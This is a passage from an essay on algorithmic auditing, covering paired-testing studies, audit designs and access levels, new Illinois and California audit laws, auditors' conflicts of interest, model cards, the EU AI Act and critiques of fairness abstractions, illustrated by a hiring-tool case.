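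The method predates algorithmic audits. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), social scientists, advocates and community organisers began in the 1970s to measure housing discrimination by sending people to look for homes. In a paired test, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes and families ask about the same flat and record what the agent offers them. One pair proves little, because someone may have taken the flat between visits. A consistent difference over hundreds of pairs is hard to explain except by race.

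Employers were easier to test by post. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, and reported in 2003 that white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls than Black-sounding ones. Such studies deceive the people they test, but *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that social scientists generally accept them and that courts have found them legal. The US Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over an agent's lies in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), although she had never intended to rent.

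In the early 2010s, researchers began to test software in the same way. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, a University of Pennsylvania group, describe how Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names in 2013 and found that the advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) set out how researchers could adapt audit studies to online platforms and sorted the possible designs by how the auditor gets the data.

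### What each design can show

In a *code audit*, the auditor reads the program. If an engineer had written a rule that subtracts ten points for any career break longer than a year, the auditor would find it. But the vendor's tool learned to score applicants from records of past hiring, so no line of code mentions career breaks. Reading code is more useful for checking that a safeguard exists. When researchers Wilson and Mislove audited the candidate-screening company pymetrics, they examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data.

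*Scraping* means using a program to collect what a website displays. It is cheap, and auditors can do it without the company's help, but it works only for outputs that are publicly displayed. These include a search engine's advertisements but not a hiring tool's scores, which only recruiters can see.

*Simulated accounts*, or "sock puppets", are the most direct adaptation of paired testing. The university laboratory uses this design when it sends the grocery chain applications with and without a two-year gap. Because the laboratory controls what the applications contain, it can attribute a consistent difference in treatment to the gap. However, it can find only the faults it thinks to test for, and it learns nothing about how many real applicants have lost a chance.

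Auditors can also collect *data from users*, who volunteer records of what a system showed them. Diakopoulos considers donated data better than simulated data as evidence of how a social media feed treats people, because it records what real people saw. But volunteers may not be typical, and rejected applicants have little to donate. The bookkeeper could supply her application and rejection email, but not her score or anyone else's.

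An auditor with *access to real decisions* can count the people affected. ProPublica's journalists compared Northpointe's risk scores with defendants' later criminal records and found that the tool more often wrongly flagged Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend. An auditor could similarly compare the vendor's decisions on applicants with and without career breaks, since applications contain employment dates. Those dates would not show whether someone had spent a break caring for relatives, travelling or in prison. A difference in selection rates would not prove that the breaks caused it, because applicants with breaks may also have less experience. An auditor who combined these records with paired applications could establish both the cause and the number of people affected.

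### Levels of access

Some of these designs require the company's cooperation, so a law that creates a right to audit has to specify what the auditor may see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least *black-box access*, which means submitting any inputs and seeing the outputs. The vendor keeps its trade secrets, and the auditor can run the same test on different tools, repeat it after an update, and try hypothetical applicants before the tool goes on sale. The auditor can also attribute the results to the tool itself. If the auditor changes only the gap in an application and the score reliably falls, the tool penalises gaps, whatever the vendor intended.

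A laboratory that has to test the chain by submitting fictitious applications gets weaker evidence. The chain's recruiters read only the top quarter of applications, so a fictitious applicant's success also depends on who else applied that week. The laboratory must also vary names and addresses to avoid suspicion.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor begins by presuming that the tool complies, much as a court presumes innocence, and abandons the presumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. Suppose that the laboratory sends 100 pairs of applications and both members of a pair get the same result in 80 cases. In the other 20 the tool advances only one of the two, and in 15 of those it advances the applicant without a gap. If gaps made no difference, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 15 or more heads would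 be

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 20 tosses. A legislator willing to fail 5% of compliant tools by mistake would count this result as a failure, but one willing to fail only 1% would not.

Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption to the legal burden of proof. If the law presumed that a tool discriminated until the vendor showed otherwise, an inconclusive audit would count against the vendor instead of in its favour. Once legislators have settled questions like this, statisticians can work out how much evidence, and therefore how much access, an auditor needs.

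Black-box access has limits, as Cen and Alur acknowledge. An auditor cannot use it to learn what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To prove negligence, the bookkeeper would want the vendor's test records and emails, because paired applications, however many, cannot supply that evidence.

Internal data can help explain a result. For example, the training records might show that earlier customers rarely hired people with employment gaps. These records are less conclusive evidence of how the tool behaves, because a model may not pick up a given pattern in its training data.

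Access to the *model and code* lets the auditor examine or alter the model's parameters. In an example from Diakopoulos, an auditor uses a language model's parameters to check whether further training would undermine its safety guardrails. Cen and Alur also describe partial access, such as to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and they think auditors often do not need to see the whole development process. The bookkeeper's case is harder because a full audit might need access to three companies: the vendor, the company whose model the vendor adapted, and the chain, which chose the cutoff.

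### What auditors report

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work. Of the 152 people who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Just 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. Age, sex, and race or ethnicity were the only protected characteristics that more than half of the auditors considered.

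The auditors complained mostly about a lack of power. None of the internal auditors lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, but 58% of paid contractors and 50% of independent outsiders did. Of the auditors who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% could not get companies to commit to fixing the problems they found. 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. They also published little. When the researchers asked 43 of them for links to their work, four supplied audit results, and several cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

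Almost everyone in the survey (95%) wanted the law to require audits, though 53% would limit the requirement to high-stakes systems. This is weak evidence that mandatory audits would work, because people who conduct, study or campaign for audits are likely to favour them, and only three respondents were regulators. The complaints about access and ignored advice are more informative because they describe experience, but they come from a few dozen people, mostly in the United States and Europe. They support giving auditors more legal power, though the scarcity of shared methods suggests that many auditors don't yet know how to use it well.

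### Proposals for an audit system

Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend requiring organisations that own or use AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. This would stop a vendor and its client from each leaving the auditing to the other. In the survey, 86% of respondents thought that both vendors and their clients should be responsible for bias.

Their second recommendation is to notify people when an automated system helps to judge them. The bookkeeper would learn that software had scored her application, and could then complain or contribute her data to an audit.

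Companies would also have to disclose the key findings of an audit. Most respondents agreed in principle, but 42% wanted the full code, methods and results published, while 39% wanted only the main measurements. Full disclosure would let other researchers repeat the audit, but it would also reveal more of the vendor's trade secrets.

Harm reporting would help auditors decide what to test. If twenty people told a public register that they had lost job after job following a career break, an auditor would know to send paired applications with gaps. Among the auditors who described their approach to such reports, 35% were unfamiliar with them or did not use them. The researchers would also involve the people most at risk in the audit itself, which would restore the connection that early housing studies had with communities suffering discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* describes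 how later field experiments lost that connection.

The researchers are more tentative about *accreditation*, a formal system for deciding who is competent to audit. Their respondents ranked it near the bottom of thirteen options for regulation and ranked a legal requirement to audit first. An accrediting body could exclude incompetent firms, but it would first need an agreed standard for good auditing. It might also exclude the journalists and academics who have done some of the best-known audits.

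Independent outsiders need legal protection more than a licence. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that might make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers, a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act. The journalist still felt threatened because courts were divided. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by giving some researchers special access to large platforms' data. Cen and Alur point out that these researchers can look for problems that regulators may not consider.

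### New laws in Illinois and California

Legislators in Illinois and California adopted parts of this programme in 2026. Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, none of their three laws requires bias audits of hiring tools.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must anyone undergo an audit? | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | No | No |
| Main provision | Independent audits of compliance with safety rules | State designation of expert auditors | Compulsory registration of auditors |
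| Harms covered | Catastrophic risks only | AI risks in general | Any harm against which state law requires internal controls |
| Bias and exclusion | Not covered | Neither named nor excluded | Covered only if another state law requires such controls |
| Main date | Audits from January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Under the law, a developer is "frontier" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)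 confirms that private citizens have no right to sue under it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a very high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The company whose language model the vendor adapted might well need an annual audit, but the auditor would have no reason to ask about job applicants, because even rejecting every carer in Illinois would not meet the definition.

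The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that, even for severe risks, the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. The Center supports the law but warns that nobody can audit a vague promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

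Both California bills became law on September 9, 2026. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require companies to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary in its press release.

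SB 813 also affects negligence claims. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A university laboratory sending paired applications would probably fall outside this definition, because it tests a tool's behaviour and not the vendor's internal controls. A registered auditor must report any deficiencies and the limits of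 the audit to the audited company, which need not publish the report. California has therefore begun with a form of accreditation, which the survey's respondents ranked near the bottom, and has not adopted the duty to audit that they ranked first.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports serious failures may therefore lose the client, and other companies may avoid hiring that auditor. *Outsider Oversight* cites cases from other industries in which being selected, paid or employed by the audited company compromised the auditors.

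An audit of pymetrics' hiring software appeared at an academic conference, but many members of that research community signed an open letter objecting that the company had marketed it as a "third-party audit" after funding it and supplying several of its authors. HireVue, another screening company, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its software. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and of making people accept a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report.

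Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. Companies pay the accountants who check their books, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites research on "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. Enron's auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a public board to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

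The new American laws borrow some of these remedies. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. It also makes people who worked for the company wait 12 months before auditing anything they had material responsibility for there. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. That exemption fits the prediction in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional auditing firms will do much to shape the field.

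These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor with a fixed fee can still worry about losing next year's contract. A better remedy is to stop the company from choosing its auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

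Illinois could copy much of this. It can already charge large developers a shared fee for administering the law, so it could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign the auditors itself. But dishonest audits of hiring tools would be harder to identify. The Gujarat inspectors could catch a false report by measuring the same chimney again, and financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, while two honest auditors of a hiring tool might disagree about which groups to compare and how large a difference matters. The state would need to settle those questions before it could tell a dishonest audit from an honest but unusual one.

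Independence also does not give an auditor information that the company never recorded. In Illinois, the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. An auditor with the same rights at the hiring vendor would find no documents about career breaks if the engineers had never discussed them.

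## The case for internal audits and written documentation

The university laboratory sends its paired applications to the grocery chain only after the vendor has trained its tool on past hiring records and sold it, and the bookkeeper has lost her chance. Defenders of internal audits argue that only the vendor's own staff could have acted sooner. The staff know why they made each design choice, have access to the training data, and can still change the tool or decide not to sell it.

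*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal audits and sets out a procedure for them. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper points out that outsiders can often see only a model's outputs, because companies treat training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. In the 2022 survey of auditors, only contractors and independent outsiders reported a lack of access, which supports this point.

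### The five stages of an internal audit

An internal audit of this kind compares a product with the company's own declared principles. Raji and colleagues took much of the procedure from the makers of aircraft and medical devices, who have to document their designs as they go. Their examples are a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse, but the same stages would fit the hiring vendor.

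*Scoping* comes before any testing. The product team hands over its requirements and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use, with help from independent experts and groups the product might affect. They also write a social impact assessment, which describes the likely harms and their severity. An advocate for carers could raise career breaks at this stage.

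In the *mapping* stage, the auditors find out who is building what by drawing up a stakeholder map and a diagram of the system and reporting on interviews with the engineers. The interviews can reveal sensible decisions that combine badly. One engineer might train the tool to predict past hiring decisions because the data is plentiful, while another adds "months since last job" as an input, and neither notices that the two choices together penalise carers. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. With the child abuse tool, a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death.

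*Artifact collection* means gathering the engineers' documents and checking them against a design checklist. If some are missing, the auditors can ask the team to write them or write them themselves. In the photo booth example, a record of the training images shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors would have reason to test the booth on older customers.

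During *testing*, the auditors try to make the product fail. They write up the results and rank each danger by likelihood and severity in a risk chart. The vendor's auditors could run thousands of paired applications through the tool in an afternoon, without the chain's other applicants affecting the results.

*Reflection* produces the documents that managers act on: a final risk analysis, a plan for fixing the faults, a design history file containing all the earlier documents, and a summary report. Raji and colleagues suggest retraining the photo booth's model on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. They think the company might have to cancel the child abuse tool. The hiring vendor could remove employment dates from the tool's inputs and run the test again.

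Both clients are invented, so the paper proposes a design for an audit but gives no evidence that companies act on the results. It also does not specify how large a difference between groups a company should tolerate.

### Datasheets, model cards and impact assessments

Two kinds of document do most of the work in the collection stage. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where manufacturers publish one for every component. Their version has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), in seven groups:

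- **Motivation:** Who created the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it?
- **Composition:** What does each record represent? Is anything missing? Is the sample representative, and which groups of people does it identify?
- **Collection:** How and when did the creators get the data? Did the people in it know and consent?
- **Preprocessing:** What did the creators clean, label or remove, and did they keep the original?
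- **Uses:** What have people used the data for, and for which tasks should nobody use it?
- **Distribution:** Who may have the data, and on what terms?
- **Maintenance:** Who corrects errors and issues updates?

The vendor would struggle to answer the question about missing information, because its records show whom earlier customers hired but not which rejected applicants would have done the job well. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers, because they hope writing a datasheet will make a dataset's creators think about what they are doing.

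A model card describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposes a card of one or two pages with nine sections. A candid card for the hiring tool might read as follows.

| Section | What the developer should explain | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when and how | The vendor adapted another company's language model |
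| Intended use | Purposes, users, and uses to avoid | Helps recruiters decide what to read first; do not reject anyone unread |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Sex, race, age, career breaks |
| Metrics | Measures and cutoffs, and the reasons for them | Share of each group that scores in the top quarter |
| Evaluation data | Which data the developer tested on, and why | Past applications to three retailers |
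| Training data | The same details, where possible | Records of whom earlier customers hired |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Top-quarter scores: 24% of women, 26% of men; 11% with a career break, 27% without |
| Ethical considerations | Risks to the people affected | Past employers may have disliked career breaks |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | Read every application that has a long break |

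The invented results in the table are consistent with one another. Suppose that 3 in 16 women and 1 in 16 men have had a career break, and that the tool treats the sexes alike in every other way. The selection rates are then

women: (13 × 27% + 3 × 11%) / 16 = 24%

men: (15 × 27% + 1 × 11%) / 16 = 26%

The impact ratio for sex is 24/26, or about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. For career breaks it is 11/27, or about 0.41. A vendor that left career breaks out of the "factors" section could publish an accurate and reassuring card.

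Mitchell and colleagues let developers choose the factors but urge them to examine combinations of groups. Their example is a failed discrimination suit against General Motors in 1976. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory jobs, so the judges saw no discrimination. But all the secretaries were white and all the Black factory workers were men, which left Black women with no chance of a job.

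Impact assessments cover the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* reduces them to three main questions: what a system does, who can do something about it, and who ought to decide what it may do. An assessor must also decide when to assess, whom to consult, what to make public and how people can get redress. The report separates impacts, which an assessor can measure, from harms. For example, a difference in error rates between men and women is an impact, and unfairly losing a job as a result is a harm. Critics object that whoever writes the assessment decides which impacts count.

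### From paperwork to a standard of care

If competent developers routinely write such documents, a court can ask why a defendant did not. The effort of writing a model card would be a poor excuse for not having one. For *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an employee of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. That is a very small burden (B) in the Hand formula, although running the tests that a good card reports would add far more.

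Companies can use general frameworks to organise this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Of its four functions, "govern" covers assigning responsibility for risks, "map" covers describing the system's purpose and the people it may affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with and how.

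ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is more formal. A company that adopts it must assess risks and impacts, audit itself at planned intervals and have its managers review the results. It can then pay an outside body for a certificate. The certificate shows that the company follows the process, not that any particular tool is fair. The hiring vendor could record the risk to carers, decide to accept it and still be certified.

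Some legislators reward companies for following a framework. Ohio did so for data security in 2018, by giving businesses a defence against certain claims over data breaches. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 1, 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation that it discovers through its own testing. It gives the same protection for violations found in an internal review if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. (Colorado's 2024 Act offered a similar defence before the legislature replaced it.)

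The incentive to avoid testing troubled Ramakrishnan, and the Texas approach weakens it. But the bookkeeper would gain little from the Texas law because it prohibits only intentional discrimination, a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union relies on internal checks more than any of these American laws do. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies recruitment tools as high-risk, so the vendor must manage risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. The vendor then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the product. No outside body has to check the work, either for recruitment tools or for most other uses on the Act's high-risk list. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products, such as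 medical devices, that already need an outside assessment.

Official technical standards will matter a great deal here. If the vendor follows them, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standards cover. Such standards were not ready in time, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which should have applied from August 2, 2026. The European Union published the amendments on July 24, 2026, and they took effect three days later, according to Cooley (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates:

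- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment
- August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products

The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. That should help internal auditors, who cannot compare racial groups without data on race.

Some deployers must also write a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they use a high-risk system. They must explain how, how often and for how long they will use it, which groups it may affect and what harm it could do. They must also describe the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The results go to a public authority. Agent Liability EU (2026), a compliance website, expected this duty to move to December 2, 2027, along with the rules for stand-alone systems.

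The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary grocery chain would not have to ask whom its hiring tool might harm, though a city council using the same tool to hire clerks would.

### How complete the documents are

Most evidence on the quality of documentation comes from Hugging Face. The older studies are out of date but provide a baseline. Liang and colleagues found that, in October 2022, 74% of 32,111 model cards had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% had cards that covered limitations.

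*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) examined 500 popular models for judging the sentiment of a text, drawn from a list from August 2024. It found that 96% of the model cards included nothing about bias, risks and limitations. The researchers also tested the models and concluded that about 88% of developers had overstated performance. An overstated figure may be worse than a blank section, since a customer might rely on it.

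More recent studies are not much more encouraging. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had a model card, with a median length of about 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract information on 97,940 models with over 100 downloads each. The software found information on technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

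The software found no statement of intended use for any model, almost certainly because of an extraction error. Researchers who read the cards of 18 popular models for *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 cards described uses to avoid. These percentages depend heavily on the method and the choice of models, so they cannot establish a trend, but there is little sign that developers have become much more forthcoming about limitations since 2022.

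Many of these developers are hobbyists who never sell anything to an employer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better guide to companies like the one that supplied the vendor's language model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

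Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) confirms that the team changed the indicators and made several harder to meet. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which the vendor would need to understand to judge whether its supplier's model was already biased.

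The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues did not test why, but business customers may be better able than consumers to insist on documentation. If so, the grocery chain could do some good by refusing to buy a tool without a model card.

Governments have had trouble documenting their own systems. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. In 2023, an audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, covering January 2019 to November 2022, found that the city had no effective AI governance. The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that the city's buildings department had no AI policies because it said it used no AI. Yet the department let inspectors use AI to look for defects in building facades without having to tell it.

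DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on August 27, 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only "partially implemented" each of the three 2023 recommendations. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the city's March report listed a record number of tools, but the city still had no complete inventory. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June, had six budgeted positions, but the city had announced nothing further about its work.

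### Who can question the documents

The vendor could fill in every section of a model card without giving anyone the power to question it. In Bovens's terms, it would offer transparency but not accountability. Raji and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also note that internal audits in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals are only one part of a wider system of required checks.

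Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of the co-authors, led Google's ethical AI team when the paper appeared. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, citing breaches of its code of conduct. Neither dispute was about a product audit, but internal auditors also depend for their jobs on the company they may have to criticize.

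Defenders of internal documentation can answer that it exists to give other forums evidence. If the vendor states in its card that career breaks do not affect scores, the university laboratory can show that the statement is false by sending paired applications. A court can order the vendor to produce its design history file, and an outside auditor can start from the engineers' own list of likely failures. Under the AI Act, authorities will be able to demand the technical documentation, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

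This answer works only if somebody asks. New York's gaps came to light because the comptroller was entitled to examine the city's records and came back three years later to check. The bookkeeper has no such right, and an authority may never open the vendor's file unless something prompts it to. Fear of lawsuits also gives the vendor a reason to put little in the file.

Legislators could change that calculation by demanding more in return for legal protection, for example by offering the defence only to vendors that gave their audit file to a regulator before anyone complained. The bookkeeper might still never read the file, but an official with the power to fine the vendor would have it.

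## The case that audits and care standards examine the wrong thing

Suppose the official finds the vendor's file in order. The vendor has removed employment dates from the tool's inputs, tested it on several groups and written a candid model card. The grocery chain still reads only a quarter of its applications, chosen by score. The file doesn't address whether this is a reasonable way to treat forty people who want a job, because nobody asked the vendor's engineers to consider it.

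Some critics think this is typical. They say auditors accept a system's purpose and boundaries and check how well it works within them, while much of the harm comes from the purpose, the institution using the system, or the decision to automate. Courts can also overlook these sources of harm. A judge applying the Hand formula would normally ask which tests the vendor should have run, not whether the chain should rank people by software at all. But a court can find it unreasonable to release a product, and the FTC's settlement with Rite Aid banned facial recognition for surveillance instead of just requiring sharper images.

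Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, compare auditing an algorithm to testing a coin for bias. A statistician can test the coin by tossing it many times. A more thorough auditor would also watch the person tossing it, since sleight of hand is more likely than the metal to cause bias. But no number of tosses can show whether a coin toss is a fair way to settle the matter. Whoever sets the scope of an audit therefore makes a political choice. HireVue, for example, kept its most controversial features, including facial analysis, out of the audit it commissioned.

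### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, blame a habit that computer science students learn at the start of their first course. *Abstraction* means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. The habit is essential to programming, but it causes trouble when engineers try to build fair software, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and not of the tools inside them. The paper names five traps:

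- **The framing trap** is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair. A vendor shows that its tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, but recruiters then prefer the men on the shortlist.
- **The portability trap** is reusing a tool in a setting that its designers did not have in mind. A vendor trains a tool on applications for sales jobs, and a grocery chain uses it to choose bookkeepers.
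- **The formalism trap** is treating a mathematical formula as the whole meaning of fairness. A welfare office wrongly cuts off equal shares of Black and white claimants and calls this fair, although none of them got a hearing.
- **The ripple effect trap** is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Once caseworkers see a fraud score beside each welfare claim, they stop asking about circumstances that the score leaves out.
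- **The solutionism trap** is assuming that the best answer must involve technology. A chain buys a ranking tool when a recruiter could read all forty applications in two hours.

The framing trap is easy to put into numbers. On the vendor's model card, 26% of men and 24% of women scored in the top quarter, an impact ratio of 0.92. Suppose that the recruiters then interview 40% of those men and 30% of those women. The shares of all applicants who get an interview are

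men: 26% × 40% = 10.4%

women: 24% × 30% = 7.2%

The ratio is now 7.2/10.4, or about 0.69, so the hiring process fails the four-fifths rule even though the tool passes it. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges, who see a defendant's risk score before deciding on bail but don't always follow it. A developer cannot promise fair bail outcomes without studying the judges as well as the score.

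An audit that checks only the four-fifths rule is also formalist. In an American disparate impact case, the ratio is only the first step. The employer can answer that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

Selbst and colleagues want engineers to keep using mathematics, but recommend drawing the boundary of a system around at least one social element as well as the technical ones. For the hiring vendor, that element might be the recruiter who reads the scores. They also draw on older studies of technology, such as the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's finding that French-designed generators and light bulbs failed in West Africa partly because the engineers had not considered how villages would share and pay for electricity.

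An auditor could follow most of this advice. The solutionism trap is harder to avoid, because a team that starts with a tool never asks whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues recommend strongly resisting new technology where the social setting is too complex to model. But refusing a tool leaves the decision with people, and the same paper describes the unaided judgements of judges and probation officers as "riddled with potential for bias". Bertrand and Mullainathan found discrimination against fictitious applicants long before hiring algorithms were common. A critic who wants the chain to scrap its tool should show that its recruiters would do better without it, which would require auditing both the tool and the recruiters.

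### How a harm becomes an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) doubt that impact assessments answer the critics, even though the assessments cover the institutions around a model. They argue that assessors partly construct the impacts they report, because assessors and the people who judge their work have to agree which measurements will stand in for harm.

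Environmental assessment is the clearest example. An assessor estimates how much pollution a project would add to a river, compared with not building it. People downstream may fall ill, lose their crops or stop enjoying the river, but the assessor does not measure these harms directly. Connecting the pollution estimate to the harms takes several kinds of expert. A chemist knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how it affects children's learning.

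Metcalf and colleagues accept that impacts are real even when nobody measures them, just as a toxin can be in a river that nobody has tested. But a company has to explain or reduce only the impacts that an assessment counts. In hiring, the gap between men's and women's selection rates counts because regulators, auditors and vendors all recognise it. The gap between carers and everyone else may be much larger, but the vendor does not have to address it until an assessment counts it too.

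It therefore matters who writes the list of impacts. In American environmental assessments, one organisation proposes the project and a government agency can demand changes. A company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself also decides which findings to act on, so it is both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms. Supporters of these assessments answer that the public is a second forum, which can boycott the company. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to choose impacts as close as possible to the harms people experience, with help from several kinds of expert and the affected communities. They also want a forum that can order changes.

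This is a good argument against treating any list of impacts as complete, but it does not show that measurement is the problem. A list written by carers would leave things out too. People can take a harm to a court or a newspaper before any assessor has defined it, if they know about the harm. The bookkeeper doesn't know about hers, so she depends on the list more than most people do.

### The health-care algorithm

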